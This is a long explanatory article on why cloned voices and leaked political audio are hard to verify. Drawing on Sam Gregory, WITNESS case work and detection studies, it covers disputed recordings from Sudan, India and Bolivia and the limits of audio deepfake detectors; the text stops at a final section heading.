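# Sam Gregory on why cloned voices and leaked audio are so hard to verify

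## Why Gregory thinks audio is harder to check than images or video

Sam Gregory is a human rights advocate and technologist who works on deepfakes, which are images, video or audio made or altered with AI so that a person seems to say or do something they never did. He spent 25 years at WITNESS, an organisation that helps people use video and technology to defend human rights. The musician Peter Gabriel was the main force behind its founding, in the years after a bystander filmed Los Angeles police officers beating Rodney King in 1991. In 2018 Gregory launched WITNESS's "Prepare, Don't Panic" initiative. He told the Carnegie Council in early 2024 that "Don't Panic" was a response to the hype of the time. Commentators were predicting that deepfakes would disrupt elections before the technology could do so, and the alarm gave people a way to discredit honest journalists. "Prepare" meant building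 detection tools and public understanding early, with help from reporters and activists whose own evidence had been called fake. WITNESS announced that Gregory would step down as executive director on August 28, 2026, and Polly Fields, who had served seven years on its board, has been interim director since October. Gregory is now a visiting scholar at American University and a board member of the Scott Trust, which owns The Guardian, according to his Tech Policy Press contributor profile, *Sam Gregory*.

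While he was still director, Gregory argued that audio is unusually hard to check. People cannot reliably hear that a voice is fake, and they cannot trace a sound clip to its source the way they can trace a picture. Because voices are now so easy to clone, a politician caught on tape can also claim the recording is AI and have a fair chance of being believed.

### How voice cloning works

Voice cloning uses AI to produce new speech that sounds like a particular person, from a sample of that person's voice. Hany Farid, a media forensics researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, has described two methods, which are relayed in the Global Investigative Journalism Network's reporter guide *How to Identify and Investigate AI Audio Deepfakes*. In text-to-speech, the user uploads a recording of the target and types what the target should say, and the software supplies the pace, stress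 and intonation. In speech-to-speech, the user records the statement in their own voice and the software converts it into the target's voice, so the timing, feeling and hesitations can come from a human performance.

Both routes need a sample of the target. Farid said that a single minute could be enough, with tools that cost $5 a month. Gregory (2023), in *Advances in Deepfake Technology*, his written testimony to a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives that November, also gave the figure of a minute. He added that research pointed to a fall to a few seconds, with clones that would also keep the speaker's emotion and the acoustics of the setting. (Elsewhere in the same testimony he listed cloning from a few seconds of audio among the things already widely available, so the forecast was arguably out of date as he delivered it.)

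Later experiments fit that forecast. Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025), in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, used ElevenLabs, a commercial service, to clone 220 speakers from only two recorded prompts each. The study's clips averaged a little over five seconds, so each person's two recordings may have totaled about ten seconds.

Almost anyone who has spoken in public has left that much audio behind. Cloning a voice is also cheap. In January 2024, a robocall using a clone of President Biden's voice told Democrats in New Hampshire not to vote in the state's primary. The magician who made it told NBC News that the job took less than 20 minutes and cost $1, according to GIJN.

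### Listening closer

Gregory thinks it is a mistake to teach people to check a suspicious clip by listening harder. In a March 2024 television interview, PBS's *How AI-Generated Content Is Impacting Elections* (2024), he granted that a trained ear may still catch glitches in a fake, but said that the generators keep improving and that advice to hunt for glitches puts the burden on the listener. Four months earlier, he had told Congress that advice to listen "super-close" for an error, like advice to count the fingers in a picture, relies on temporary failings of the software.

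Several teams have tested how well people detect fake speech when they give a clip their full attention. In *Warning*, Mai, Bray and colleagues (2023) played genuine and AI-generated speech, in English and Mandarin, to 529 people. The listeners spotted 73% of the deepfakes, with no difference between the languages, and hearing examples beforehand helped only slightly. That figure is now mostly of historical interest because, as Barrington and colleagues point out, the experiment used a single speaker in each language, clips of 2 to 11 seconds, and synthesis software that fell short of the best commercial tools.

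Their own study had 604 listeners in two groups. The first group heard two clips in a row and judged whether the same person was speaking, without being told that AI might be involved. When both clips were real and came from one person, the typical listener said "same" every time. When one of the clips was a clone, listeners still said "same" about 80% of the time. But when the clips came from two different people with similar voices, the median listener said "same" on only 11% of trials. The second group heard one clip at a time and judged whether it was real or AI-generated. They correctly identified 67.4% of the real voices and 60.8% of the clones, where guessing would give 50%. About a fifth of them did no better than guessing on the clones.

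Lavan, Irvine and colleagues (2025) got a starker result in *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*. The team, from Queen Mary University of London and University College London, asked 50 people to judge 40 real voices and 40 clones, each built from about four minutes of speech. Listeners called the clones human 58% of the time and the real voices human 62% of the time, a difference that was not statistically significant. The researchers also calculated d-prime, a measure of sensitivity that is zero when listeners cannot tell two things apart. It was 0.10, too close to zero to be evidence of any ability to tell clones from real voices. In a later experiment with 50 new listeners it was 0.13, which was statistically significant but still tiny.

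Artificial voices that weren't based on a real person were much easier to detect. In a parallel experiment, listeners judged 41% of those voices to be human, compared with 81% of real voices. Copies of a specific person's voice did fool listeners, and those are also what a political forger wants.

These studies used different software, speakers and clips, so their results can't be read as a steady decline from 73% to nothing. Lavan and colleagues removed breaths, background noise and silences from every recording, including the real ones, and listeners might have used those as cues. Their listeners also judged strangers' voices, whereas a reporter who covers a minister every week knows how that minister talks. Barrington and colleagues found that longer and unscripted clips were easier to judge, which should help with a leaked conversation.

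Listening can also still catch crude fakes. When one of Biden circulated in 2023, the Ukrainian fact-checkers at StopFake played it to native speakers of American English, who noticed at once that the vowel in "patriot" was wrong. Olga Yurkova, StopFake's cofounder, told GIJN that ordinary listening works mostly for low-quality fakes. Most people who come across a clip in a chat group also don't listen as carefully as paid volunteers in an experiment. Gregory said on the podcast Computer Says Maybe in 2025 that even people who spend their lives spotting deepfakes do not examine everything they scroll past.

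The research supports Gregory's narrow point that careful listening is unreliable. The evidence is mixed on whether people detect fakes less reliably by ear than by eye. Claire Wardle, a misinformation researcher at Brown University who appeared with him on PBS, said they do, but Gregory made no such claim there. Barrington and colleagues, reviewing earlier work, note that people sort real headshots from AI-generated ones no better than chance, which suggests that a still photograph of a face is, if anything, harder to judge than a voice.

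People have sometimes found video easier to judge than audio. In *Human detection of political speech deepfakes across transcripts, audio, and video*, Groh, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues (2024) ran five experiments in which 2,215 people tried to tell real political speeches from fabricated ones. Participants did worse with the sound alone than with the full video, though still better than chance. They also found a deepfake harder to recognise when its soundtrack came from text-to-speech software than when a voice actor had recorded it. The study predates the video generators of 2025. If audio is harder to check than a picture, the reason must be something other than people's ability to hear a fake.

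### No reverse search for sound

Gregory thinks audio is harder to check because there is no equivalent of reverse image search for finding other sources of a recording. A reverse image search compares a picture with those a search engine has indexed and returns the pages where the same image or a similar one has appeared. The checker may find the original photograph from before someone doctored it, or a copy that is years older than the event in the caption. Gregory's example on PBS was a set of AI-generated pictures of Donald Trump posing with Black voters. He said anyone who ran them through a reverse search would have found news coverage about them.

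The gap matters because tracing is central to SIFT, the routine Gregory recommends to the public: stop, investigate the source, find other coverage, trace the original. The last step is harder with audio. Leaked recordings tend to make the middle two harder as well. They usually come without the original file and from an unnamed source, so people don't know whom to investigate, and if the conversation was private, there may be no independent report of it.

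The contrast with images can be exaggerated. A search engine can't find the original of a picture generated from scratch, because there isn't one, though it may still show where the picture first appeared. Some audio can also be traced. If a forger spliced a clip together from a published speech, searching for the words may lead back to that speech. But such a search won't help verify a phone call that nobody else recorded, which is the typical form of a political leak.

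Yurkova also told GIJN that audio is a concern because a sound clip offers fewer contextual clues than a video. Footage of a meeting shows a room, clothes and other people, and a checker can compare each with other records from the same day. A recorded phone call may contain only the voice, the words and any background noise. Audio clips also spread through private chats on services like WhatsApp, where fact-checkers may not see them until late.

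### "It was AI"

Gregory told Congress that WITNESS kept seeing people dismiss genuine material from journalists and human rights defenders by claiming that AI had made it. Several of the recent cases involved audio, and he cited one from India. He said that with audio, the claim had become "a plausible excuse, not a hypothetical".

A few weeks into 2024, Gregory told the Carnegie Council that he would believe someone who worried that a piece of audio might be fake, because he knew how easy fake audio was to make. He would think it unlikely if someone told him that a politician's face had been swapped into a video of the previous day's riot, because the tools available then could not do it. Video tools have improved a great deal since, so the contrast is weaker now.

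The liar's dividend is the advantage an accused person gains from being able to dismiss a real recording as fake, because everyone knows that fakes are possible. It doesn't require a deepfake, only a public that believes, correctly, that voices are easy to clone, and some delay before anyone can show that the recording is genuine. Gregory described this delay on PBS. Someone says something compromising on tape, the tape comes out, and the person immediately blames AI. While the public hears that AI can fake almost anything, experts may need several days to conclude that the recording is, say, 90% likely to be authentic, which still leaves the person some room to deny it.

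The tactic works on video as well. When the Lincoln Project, a group that campaigns against Trump, released a compilation of unflattering clips of him, Trump replied that its makers were using AI. Gregory thought many such denials exploit people's fear of AI more than what the technology can do. A denial about a voice recording is harder to dismiss, because AI can fake voices.

How often this happens is uncertain. WITNESS runs the Deepfakes Rapid Response Force, which passes suspect media to volunteer forensic experts. Gregory told the Carnegie Council that "maybe the majority" of the cases the Force received were attempts to dismiss real footage, but this was a spoken estimate that covered every kind of media.

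Lavan and colleagues found a similar effect in the laboratory, though they had not set out to study it. They used the same 40 human recordings in two of their experiments. One group of listeners heard them mixed with the less convincing artificial voices and called 81% of them human, while another heard them mixed with clones and called only 62% human. When a third group heard all the types together, the figure was 72%. The researchers suggest that good clones led people to second-guess real voices. The recordings were short, cleaned-up sentences from strangers, so the conditions were far from those of a political scandal. Still, the results are a fairly direct sign that convincing fakes make people doubt real recordings, and a lying politician relies on that doubt.

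### Is audio the hardest case?

Gregory's wording is more cautious than his colleagues' superlatives. On PBS he said that with audio it was "particularly hard" to move from listening to tracing, the next stage.

In 2024, shirin anlen (who writes her name in lower case), the manager of the Rapid Response project in its pilot phase, told GIJN that no other kind of AI fake seemed so easy to produce or so difficult to catch as audio. Her reasons only partly overlap with Gregory's. She said that a checker often needs to know the speaker and how they talk, that recordings come with background noise, music or several people speaking at once, and that there is no face to check for glitches. She also said that the field was less ready for audio than for video. During the pilot, about 40 experts analysed dozens of suspicious clips. The team chose six high-impact cases for deep investigation, all to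 do with elections or human rights, and four were audio.

WITNESS held this view just as strongly nearly two years later. In *Five Things 2025 Taught Us About AI Deception and Detection*, Wojciak and anlen (2025) called audio "the most prevalent and yet the most challenging type of AI manipulation". Zuzanna Wojciak works with anlen on detection at WITNESS, and their article reviews a year of Rapid Response cases, including alleged leaked calls from Bolivia, Iraq and Georgia. They singled out audio even though they also reported a sharp rise in suspected AI videos that year. They describe a complication specific to voices, which is that the speaker may be a human impersonator. A recording made without AI can therefore still be fake, so a checker has to establish who is talking as well as how the sound was made.

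The evidence for "most prevalent" is weaker than the evidence for "most challenging". Journalists and fact-checkers refer cases to WITNESS, often because they lack the tools to settle them, and the team then picked the highest-stakes cases for the pilot's deep investigations. A fact-checker who can resolve a doubtful picture with a reverse image search has little reason to refer it. The caseload would therefore lean towards audio even if fake pictures were far more common overall, and four out of six is a very small count anyway. The same network of experts handled images, video and sound, so they could compare how challenging each was.

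## The disputed recordings from Sudan, West Africa and India

Gregory's main examples are three audio clips that reached the Deepfakes Rapid Response Force in 2023, all of which people claimed were AI fakes. He described them in *When AI can fake reality, who can you trust?* (2023), a talk at TED Democracy that November. According to Gregory, the experts found the Sudanese clip to be real, could not decide about the West African one, and concluded that the Indian one was at least partly real. He gave each case only a few sentences, and the fuller accounts from analysts and reporters are more complicated.

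### Sudan: a general rumoured to be dead

War broke out in Sudan on April 15, 2023 between the army, led by Abdel Fattah al-Burhan, and the Rapid Support Forces (RSF), a paramilitary group led by Mohamed Hamdan Dagalo, also known as Hemedti. Rumours soon spread that Dagalo had died. On May 22, a Twitter account in his name posted an audio recording, supposedly of him. Some Sudanese believed he was alive and the recording was real, while others thought he was already buried and AI had produced the voice.

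The case report *Mohamed Hamdan Dagalo Audio Clip* (2023) presents two companies' analyses of the clip. Medex Forensics found a pattern of pure digital silence, which suggested that someone had at least edited the file carefully. DeepMedia, which makes software for both generating and detecting AI media, ran overlapping two-second pieces of the recording through its detector and found the clip authentic "with 98% confidence". The company had trained the detector on more than a million synthetic samples and two million real ones, in over 15 languages including Arabic. In validation tests on new speakers, the detector's error rates were just under 4%, and its accuracy for Arabic was 98%.

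That test had two large gaps. DeepMedia had not trained or validated the detector on at least seven voice-generation tools, several of which do speech-to-speech conversion. It also had not checked whether someone had spliced the clip together from older recordings. Splicing was an obvious possibility because the man was supposed to be dead, and Medex had already seen signs of editing. DeepMedia concluded in writing only that the clip was "unlikely to have been generated through AI", subject to those limits.

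Others described the result more strongly. Two days after the clip appeared, Mohamed Siddig Abdalla (2023) reposted the whole report on the forum SudaneseOnline, under an Arabic headline that translates as "WITNESS: Hemedti's latest audio clip is 98% natural". The technology news site Rest of World reported in *An Indian politician says scandalous audio clips are AI deepfakes* (2023) that the analysis had found the recording "very likely authentic". On stage, Gregory said that experts had used an algorithm to prove it was authentic "almost without a shadow of a doubt".

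Gregory's version is too strong, because one detector with known blind spots can't prove that a recording is genuine, even if it gives a high score. Rest of World's wording is fair if "authentic" means only that AI did not generate the voice.

Gregory's colleague Raquel Vazquez Llorente was more careful in *Deepfakes in the Dock* (2024). She wrote that WITNESS had received two audio files and a video from the official accounts of the RSF or Dagalo, and that none of the experts it consulted saw apparent signs of AI manipulation. She added that detectors are less accurate in languages other than English and that the finding did not rule out more traditional editing.

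The rumour was wrong. The Thomson Foundation's *Information Manipulation in Sudan*, a study of the country's online disinformation in late 2025, describes Dagalo as still in control of the RSF. His survival removes the main reason for doubting the clip, though it doesn't prove that he recorded it.

In this case, Dagalo's side wanted people to believe the recording of him, and his enemies gained from calling it fake. African Arguments' *The Deepfake is a powerful weapon in the war in Sudan* describes a campaign by army supporters to persuade people that Dagalo was dead and that AI had made all of his recordings, including ones that independent analysts had found genuine.

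### West Africa: no conclusion

Gregory said the experts "couldn't reach a definitive conclusion" about the second clip because the audio came from Twitter and had background noise. He didn't name the country, the speaker or the person who called the clip fake.

WITNESS later described what may be the same case. In *Audiovisual Generative AI and Conflict Resolution*, Vazquez Llorente, Gildea and anlen (2024) wrote that the first case the Force passed to its experts was a suspected AI recording from Nigeria. It appeared to be a phone call, with poor sound, background noise and people talking over each other. These details fit Gregory's account, but nothing in the paper links the case to his talk.

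The Nigerian case shows why such clips are hard to analyse. Developers usually train detectors on clean recordings made in controlled conditions, and this clip was very different. One team asked for time to retrain its models with background noise, which made its results more accurate but delayed the response by 10 days. The public may make up its mind about a political recording in that time.

An inconclusive result also meant that someone could go on denying a real recording, while the target of a fake had no expert finding to clear their name.

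### India: two clips with different results

The Indian case is the best documented. In April 2023, K. Annamalai, leader of the Bharatiya Janata Party (BJP) in the southern state of Tamil Nadu, released a poor-quality, 26-second recording that he said was of Palanivel Thiagarajan, the state's finance minister. Thiagarajan belonged to the DMK, the state's ruling party. In the clip, he could allegedly be heard accusing members of his own party of illegally amassing $3.6 billion.

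Thiagarajan called the recording "fabricated" and "machine-generated". On April 22, he told his Twitter followers never to trust an audio clip "without an attributable source", and pointed to the AI-generated songs of Drake and The Weeknd then in the news. He later released his own analysis of the clip, citing its distortions as evidence of a deepfake.

On April 25, Annamalai released a second recording, which was 56 seconds long and much clearer. In it, Thiagarajan allegedly disparaged his own party and praised the BJP. Thiagarajan blamed a "blackmail gang" that wanted to divide the DMK, and noted that nobody had claimed to be the source of the clips.

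Nilesh Christopher, a reporter at Rest of World, took both recordings to the Force, which arranged three independent tests. Rest of World published the results that July:

| Team | First clip (26 seconds, noisy) | Second clip (56 seconds, clearer) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepMedia | Inconclusive, though the voice "sounds as though it may be AI-generated" | Authentic; its detector gave 87% confidence |
| University of Naples Federico II | Matches Thiagarajan at first, then drifts away, possibly because of noise | Authentic for its whole length |
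| Reality Defender | "Very likely fake" | Likely authentic |

The teams used different methods. The Naples group, six researchers led by Luisa Verdoliva, used speaker comparison, which measures a disputed recording against authentic samples of the alleged speaker's voice. They collected 50 minutes of clean audio from three of Thiagarajan's speeches on YouTube, including one at the Oxford Union, and calculated each disputed clip's distance from that audio. The second clip stayed within their threshold throughout. The first clip started within the threshold, but its distance from the authentic audio then grew.

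DeepMedia and Reality Defender, two companies that sell detection tools, used both software and human judgement. Reality Defender thought the first clip was missing several words in a way that a voice converter might cause. In the second clip, it heard broken sentences, filler words and changes of emotion that would be hard for a speech generator to imitate. Rijul Gupta, DeepMedia's chief executive, said it would be extremely difficult for any text-to-speech system of the time to reproduce that southern Indian accent in English so faithfully.

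Gupta's argument was about 2023 software and would be weaker if someone released the same clip today. Newer software affects the Naples result less because that result doesn't depend on what generators do poorly. Three teams reached the same answer by different methods, which is good evidence that the second recording is really Thiagarajan.

The evidence on the first clip is much weaker. Two teams couldn't tell whether it was real, and the third thought it was probably fake. The noise could explain all three findings, since it could hide the marks of a fake or make a real voice sound artificial.

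On stage, Gregory treated the two recordings as one. He said that experts had built a model of the politician's voice from "almost an hour of samples" and concluded, despite the man's "loud and fast claims" of AI fakery, that the audio "at least was partially real". That may well be true of the clips taken together, but he did not say that there were two of them, or that the finding of authenticity applied only to the second.

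This matters because the clips contain different allegations. The first recording, which no team authenticated as a whole, contains the claim that party members had amassed $3.6 billion. Thiagarajan initially denied only that recording because the second hadn't come out yet. The experts' findings contradict his denial of the second clip, but they don't show that he lied about the first. Vazquez Llorente and colleagues summarise the case more accurately than Gregory does, describing one clip as unclear and the other as authentic, but they too leave out Reality Defender's verdict of "very likely fake".

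### The fake recordings of Omar al-Bashir

Other recordings from Sudan did turn out to be fake. In late August 2023, an anonymous TikTok account began posting dozens of what it called "leaked recordings" of Omar al-Bashir, the president the army overthrew in 2019. Nobody had seen him in public for a year, and many people believed he was seriously ill. The clips received hundreds of thousands of views before a BBC investigation found that they were made with voice-cloning software, according to the technology news site The Decoder. Gregory cited that investigation in his written testimony to Congress, which listed Sudan, Slovakia and the UK as places where people had recently used AI audio for political deception.

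According to the technology site TechRound, the BBC first asked experts on Sudan about the voice. One of them, Ibrahim Haithar, said that it sounded like al-Bashir but doubted that such a sick man could speak so clearly. Still, the recordings could have been old, or al-Bashir could have recovered. The most conclusive evidence later came from a user of X who recognised the first clip, in which the former president seemed to criticise General Burhan. The clip matched a Facebook Live broadcast that someone else had aired two days earlier.

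Ordinary reporting and one listener's memory, rather than a detector, settled the question. Speech-to-speech cloning would also produce a match with another person's broadcast, and Vazquez Llorente and colleagues list the al-Bashir campaign as an example of audio-to-audio generation.

The case is a partial exception to Gregory's point that audio has no equivalent of reverse image search. Someone traced the clip to its source, but only because the forger had used a public broadcast and a person who had heard it came across the copy.

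### Fake audio later in the war

African Arguments reports that in March 2024 a television and radio presenter's X account shared another fake, an AI-generated recording in which the head of the army seemed to order the killing of civilians. It had 230,000 views, and hundreds of people shared it, including known politicians. That month, well-known journalists and national television also shared a fake recording of RSF leaders and civilian politicians plotting a coup. Its creator, Obai Alsadig, said he had made it as satire, with deliberately weak dialogue, to show how easy such fakes were to make.

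Yet Mohamed Sabry, a Sudanese AI researcher at Dublin City University, told African Arguments that cloning software was less effective for Sudanese dialects at the time because it had so little data to learn from. He said even inexperienced listeners could hear a robotic tone. If he was right, these flaws did little to protect people. Politicians and journalists still shared the recordings, perhaps because they listened casually or wanted to believe them.

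Speech-to-speech conversion may also avoid part of the problem, since a Sudanese performer can supply the phrasing and rhythm. Sabry expected improvement because models trained on neighbouring Arabic dialects were generalising well. His description fits the tools of about 2024, so it is a poor guide to what a forger could do in 2026.

It is harder to say how common fake audio has become in the war. Beam Reports, a Sudanese fact-checking organisation, told African Arguments in 2024 that it could not say misleading deepfakes had increased significantly over the previous six months, though it had seen AI audio attributed to people active in Sudanese affairs. Small Wars Journal (2026) describes "widespread use of generative AI in warfare" by an armed group in Sudan, a phrase that covers far more than cloned voices.

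There is better evidence that Sudanese journalists would struggle to expose a good fake. People the Thomson Foundation interviewed in 2025 described a critical lack of verification skills and resources. An official of the Sudanese journalists' union said false material had already spread and done damage by the time reporters could expose it.

### How often people dismiss real recordings

In the same month as his talk, Gregory told Congress in writing that incidents of the liar's dividend "are the most prevalent" in WITNESS's work analysing claims of deepfakes. In his spoken statement to the committee, he said more mildly that WITNESS "frequently sees" such claims.

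This was probably based on few cases. The Force had started eight months earlier, in March 2023, and Vazquez Llorente and colleagues report that it received 35 cases in its first year. They list AI-generated images, crude edits and real footage in a false context among the 35, but do not count how many were genuine recordings that someone had called fake. They report that five of the six cases that went to the experts involved suspected AI audio, one more than anlen had told GIJN.

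The caseload is also skewed towards disputes that fact-checkers can't settle themselves. Gregory's statement is good evidence that experts often have to defend real material against false claims of fakery, but not that such claims are more common than fakes in general.

A denial that looks like the liar's dividend can be hard to classify. In June 2023, the Sudanese politician Mubarak Ardol said that someone had used AI and online samples of his voice to fake a phone call in which he mocked the army's leader and seemed willing to accept any offer from the RSF. African Arguments presents the case as a warning about politicians who disown real recordings, but reports no forensic test of the call. Without one, readers can't tell whether Ardol lied or someone forged the call. The same doubt remains about Thiagarajan's first clip, even though three teams of experts examined it.

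## How audio detection works and where it fails

The experts who examined Thiagarajan's recordings used detectors, which look for signs that audio is synthetic, and speaker comparison, which measures how closely the voice matches known recordings of him. A forgery can pass both tests.

### Detectors

A detector scores how likely a recording is to be AI-generated. To build one, a developer collects many recordings and labels them as real or synthetic. Most recent detectors start from an existing speech model that has already learned general patterns from a large amount of audio. *Toward Noise-Aware Audio Deepfake Detection* (Sen, Luqman and Chattopadhyay, 2025) describes a typical design. The speech model turns a segment of audio, two seconds long in this paper, into a list of numbers called features. A small final layer, trained on the labelled examples, converts the features into a score.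 Synthetic speech can contain slight irregularities, for instance at high frequencies, and training aims to make the score respond to them. The user chooses a threshold and treats any clip that scores above it as fake.

A low threshold catches more fakes but also wrongly flags more real recordings (false positives). Researchers therefore compare detectors by their equal error rate, which is the error rate at the threshold where the share of fakes a detector misses equals the share of real recordings it flags. A lower rate is better, and 50% is no better than chance.

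The equal error rate somewhat overstates how well a detector works in practice, because researchers find the right threshold by using clips they already know are real or fake, which a fact-checker with one leaked phone call cannot do. In *ML-ITW*, Li, Xue and colleagues (2026) ran one detector on a collection of English YouTube clips. Its equal error rate was about 7%, but it classified only 56% of the clips correctly, presumably because the threshold it had learned in training was wrong for them.

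### Speaker comparison

Speaker comparison software converts each authentic sample of the alleged speaker, and the disputed clip, into numbers that describe the voice, then calculates the distance between the samples and the clip. A distance below a threshold means the clip is consistent with that speaker, as the Naples team found with Thiagarajan's second recording.

The method comes from criminal casework, where the question is whether the same person is speaking in the recordings. In *Forensic phonetic methods in authentic and synthetic sample comparison*, Wormald, Gibb-Reid and Hughes point out that cloning raises a different question: whether the known speaker or software produced the voice. Developers design cloning tools to match the target's voice, so a close match is weaker evidence than it used to be.

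The three researchers, forensic phoneticians at the University of York, write that forensic laboratories lack robust ways to detect clones, especially across accents. They have recorded 16 speakers of four varieties of English and are using ElevenLabs to clone their voices. They want to find which features of speech still distinguish a person from their clone.

### Impersonators and edits

The two tests should give roughly these results:

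| What the recording is | Detector | Speaker comparison |
|---|---|---|
| The alleged speaker, unedited | No sign of AI | Match |
| An AI clone | Sign of AI | Possible match, if the clone is good |
| A human impersonator | No sign of AI | Probably no match |
| The speaker's real words, cut and rearranged | No sign of AI | Match |

A Georgian case from 2025 shows why one test may not be enough. In a leaked phone call, Archimandrite Dorote Yurashvili, a senior Orthodox cleric, appeared to retract his support for protesters. According to Wojciak and anlen, fact-checkers asked the Deepfakes Rapid Response Force whether AI had generated the audio, whether it was authentic, and whether the archimandrite was speaking. A detector can help with only the first question.

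Edited recordings are harder to detect because the voice really is the speaker's. In August 2025, the fact-checking site Bolivia Verifica examined a leaked recording in which Luis Fernando Camacho, governor of Santa Cruz, seemed to criticise an ally's election campaign. Two teams of international experts found that AI had not created it, but an analysis for edits found possible cuts, according to Ground News' *Camacho's Audio Criticizing Doria Medina Has No Traces of Ai* (2025).

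Nine months later, a Bolivian vice minister presented what he said was a new recording of former president Evo Morales. Bolivia Verifica found that someone had cut up and reordered an authentic recording from June 2025, according to Ground News' *Government Presents as Recent an Audio by Evo Morales* (2026). The fact-checkers were able to match the words and sounds to the older version only because it was already public.

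### Background noise

Sen and colleagues tested how noise affects detectors by adding sounds from homes, offices, streets and transport to a standard collection of real and synthetic speech. The mixtures ranged from nearly clean to so noisy that the background was louder than the voice. The detectors made more errors as the noise increased, and they often mistook noisy real speech for fake speech.

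Training on noisy examples helped when Sen and colleagues adjusted the whole speech model and not just its final layer. At moderate to high noise levels, this cut the equal error rate by about 10 to 15 percentage points, but the model still sometimes confused real and fake audio.

Experts can sometimes assess noisy audio. In 2025, the Force received a poor-quality recording in which an Indonesian minister allegedly berated his staff. Wojciak and anlen report that experts could still confirm the detection tool's result because they knew what AI audio was capable of. Their article doesn't give that result, and an expert's agreement with a tool is weaker evidence than an independent confession or an original file.

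### Compression and re-recording

Each time someone uploads or forwards a clip, software may compress it and discard some of the detail that detectors need. Re-recording does more damage. If someone plays a leaked call on one phone and records it on another, the loudspeaker, the room and the second microphone all change the sound. The new file also lacks the original's metadata, such as the recording time and device.

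This happened with an alleged WhatsApp conversation in which Morales planned to disrupt Bolivia's 2025 elections. The Force received a recording of the leak playing on another device. According to La Nación's *Fiscalía boliviana abre investigación contra Morales por "terrorismo"*, Morales denied that a call, probably the same one, was authentic. A senator close to him accused their opponents of using AI, the article reports.

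In *AT-ADD*, Xie, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested detectors on this problem in a competition. Two sets of fake speech were clips that someone had played aloud and recorded again. On average, the top five systems caught 83% of the fakes in one set and 87% in the other, but nearly all the fakes from most other sources. Individual systems' results ranged from 73% to 99%, even though several teams had simulated re-recording during training.

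Another competition, described in *RADAR Challenge 2026* (Luong, Liu and colleagues, 2026), focused on compression and other kinds of degradation. Teams first developed their systems on English recordings. The final test had more than 100,000 recordings in English, Singapore English, Mandarin, Taiwanese Mandarin, Japanese and Vietnamese. The first round was easier, but the organisers used software to add echo, background music and compression to the clips in both rounds.

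Li and colleagues collected 28 hours of real and fake speech by 180 public figures, in 14 languages, from seven online platforms, including YouTube, X, TikTok and Facebook. They ran 11 detectors on these clips and on a standard set of laboratory recordings. Nine had equal error rates below 8% on the laboratory recordings, but all 11 had rates between 40% and 50% on the social media clips.

Both studies included a detector with the same basic design, trained on the same laboratory data from 2019, so their results can be set side by side:

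| Test | Equal error rate of the 2019-trained detector | Lowest rate any system achieved |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory recordings | 0.15% | 0.15% |
| RADAR, first round (degraded English) | 37.71% | 1.27% |
| RADAR, final round (degraded, six language varieties) | 42.6% | 5.10% |
| ML-ITW (social media clips, 14 languages) | 49.40% | 27.65% |

The 2019-trained detector went from almost perfect to almost useless. The much lower rates in the right-hand column for RADAR show that developers can overcome a lot of degradation if they train for it. Li and colleagues got their best result by training the same kind of detector on a different dataset, and a competition might have produced a better one.

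RADAR may also have been easier than real casework. Luong and colleagues acknowledge that simulated degradation may not reproduce what happens to audio on real platforms. All their fakes came from text-to-speech systems, so the test did not cover speech-to-speech conversion. More than 40% of the fakes used commercial services' ready-made voices, which aren't clones of a particular target. The clips in ML-ITW are realistic, but their language, platform and cloning software all vary at once, so nobody can tell how much of the failure is due to compression.

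### Unfamiliar languages

Detectors can do badly on languages missing from their training data. Wojciak and anlen write that this limited the Force's analysis of clips in Khmer, Bolivian Spanish and Libyan Arabic. Experts who didn't know the local language also had to rely on the tools' scores and couldn't spot likely mistakes. A linguist who was a native Spanish speaker studied the grammar and speech rhythms in a supposed recording of Morales and helped confirm that it was authentic.

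The training data for audio detectors is narrow. *Ethical and Technical Limits of Deepfake Speech Datasets* (Staněk, Trnovská and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 39 collections of real and fake speech and found that 25 covered only one language, usually English or Chinese.

Test results by language are erratic, however. Li and colleagues compared three detectors on each of their 14 languages. On French, one had an equal error rate of 16% and another had 80%, so the second tended to score real clips as more suspicious than fakes. On Hebrew, the first had a rate of 45% and the second had 1%. All three did no better than chance on Ukrainian, but each had its highest error rate on a different language. Some languages had few clips, so the individual figures are unreliable.

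Xie and colleagues found only a weak link between how well detectors performed in a language and how much training data that language had. Across 58 languages, the top five systems averaged about 82% on those with the least data and 87% on those with the most, on a score that weights real and fake speech equally. For the winning system, the gap was less than two points. A lack of training data probably makes detectors worse, but a detector trained on the right language can still fail on a bad recording.

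### Unfamiliar cloning software

A detector is trained on the fakes its developer had, but a forger can use a newer tool. All the synthetic speech in Xie and colleagues' final test came from sources the teams hadn't trained on. The top systems performed well on most of these sources. The main exception was BigVGAN, which produces the final sound wave in a speech generator. The top five systems caught only 73% of its fakes on average, and the weakest caught 63%.

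The systems made even bigger errors on real recordings from unfamiliar sources. On one collection of real speech, the most accurate of the five wrongly flagged 20% of clips as fake, and the least accurate flagged 83%. That system's detection rate for fakes was high partly because it labeled so many clips fake.

Developers may not notice such weaknesses in advance. Staněk and colleagues found that many datasets take their real speech from the same few collections, including audiobooks. A detector may learn to recognise recordings from those collections and then seem to do well on a new dataset that contains more of them.

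Analysts can reduce their dependence on a detector's training by cloning the speaker's voice themselves. In 2025, the Force examined a leaked recording in which Marcelo Claure, a Bolivian businessman, supposedly discussed his influence over the country's media. One team cloned Claure's voice and compared the result with the recording. Wojciak and anlen call the method "incredibly insightful", but it requires advanced skills and enough authentic speech, which may not exist for a minor official. A comparison with one clone also can't rule out a fake made with different software.

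### How accurate detectors are

In a November 2023 TED talk, Gregory said that detection tools would be 85 to 95% effective in the best circumstances. In his testimony to Congress that month, he wrote that even a combination of techniques was unlikely to be more than 85 to 90% effective. Both estimates covered images and video as well as audio.

The best audio systems of 2026 are at or near the top of those ranges. The RADAR winner had an equal error rate of 5.1%, which means it was right about 95% of the time on both real and fake clips. The winning system in Xie and colleagues' contest scored 91% on their combined measure. But these teams built their systems for the contests. By the same conversion, the 11 detectors that Li and colleagues ran on social media clips were right only 50 to 60% of the time.

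A journalist who uploads a leaked call to an online detector can't tell which of these figures applies. On stage, Gregory asked how anyone could judge a confidence score of 0.76 or 0.87 without knowing whether the tool worked on that type of manipulation. He had tried a detector that correctly identified a famous AI image of the Pope in a puffer jacket but classified an Easter bunny picture he had generated for his children as human-made.

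He also said that people need several tools because each may cover only one way of making a fake. That is sensible, but a majority vote among them may not help. When Xie and colleagues combined their top three systems this way, the result was slightly worse than the best system's alone. For nearly every clip, at least one of the top five systems was right, but an analyst with a disputed recording wouldn't know which one.

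### When most disputed clips are real

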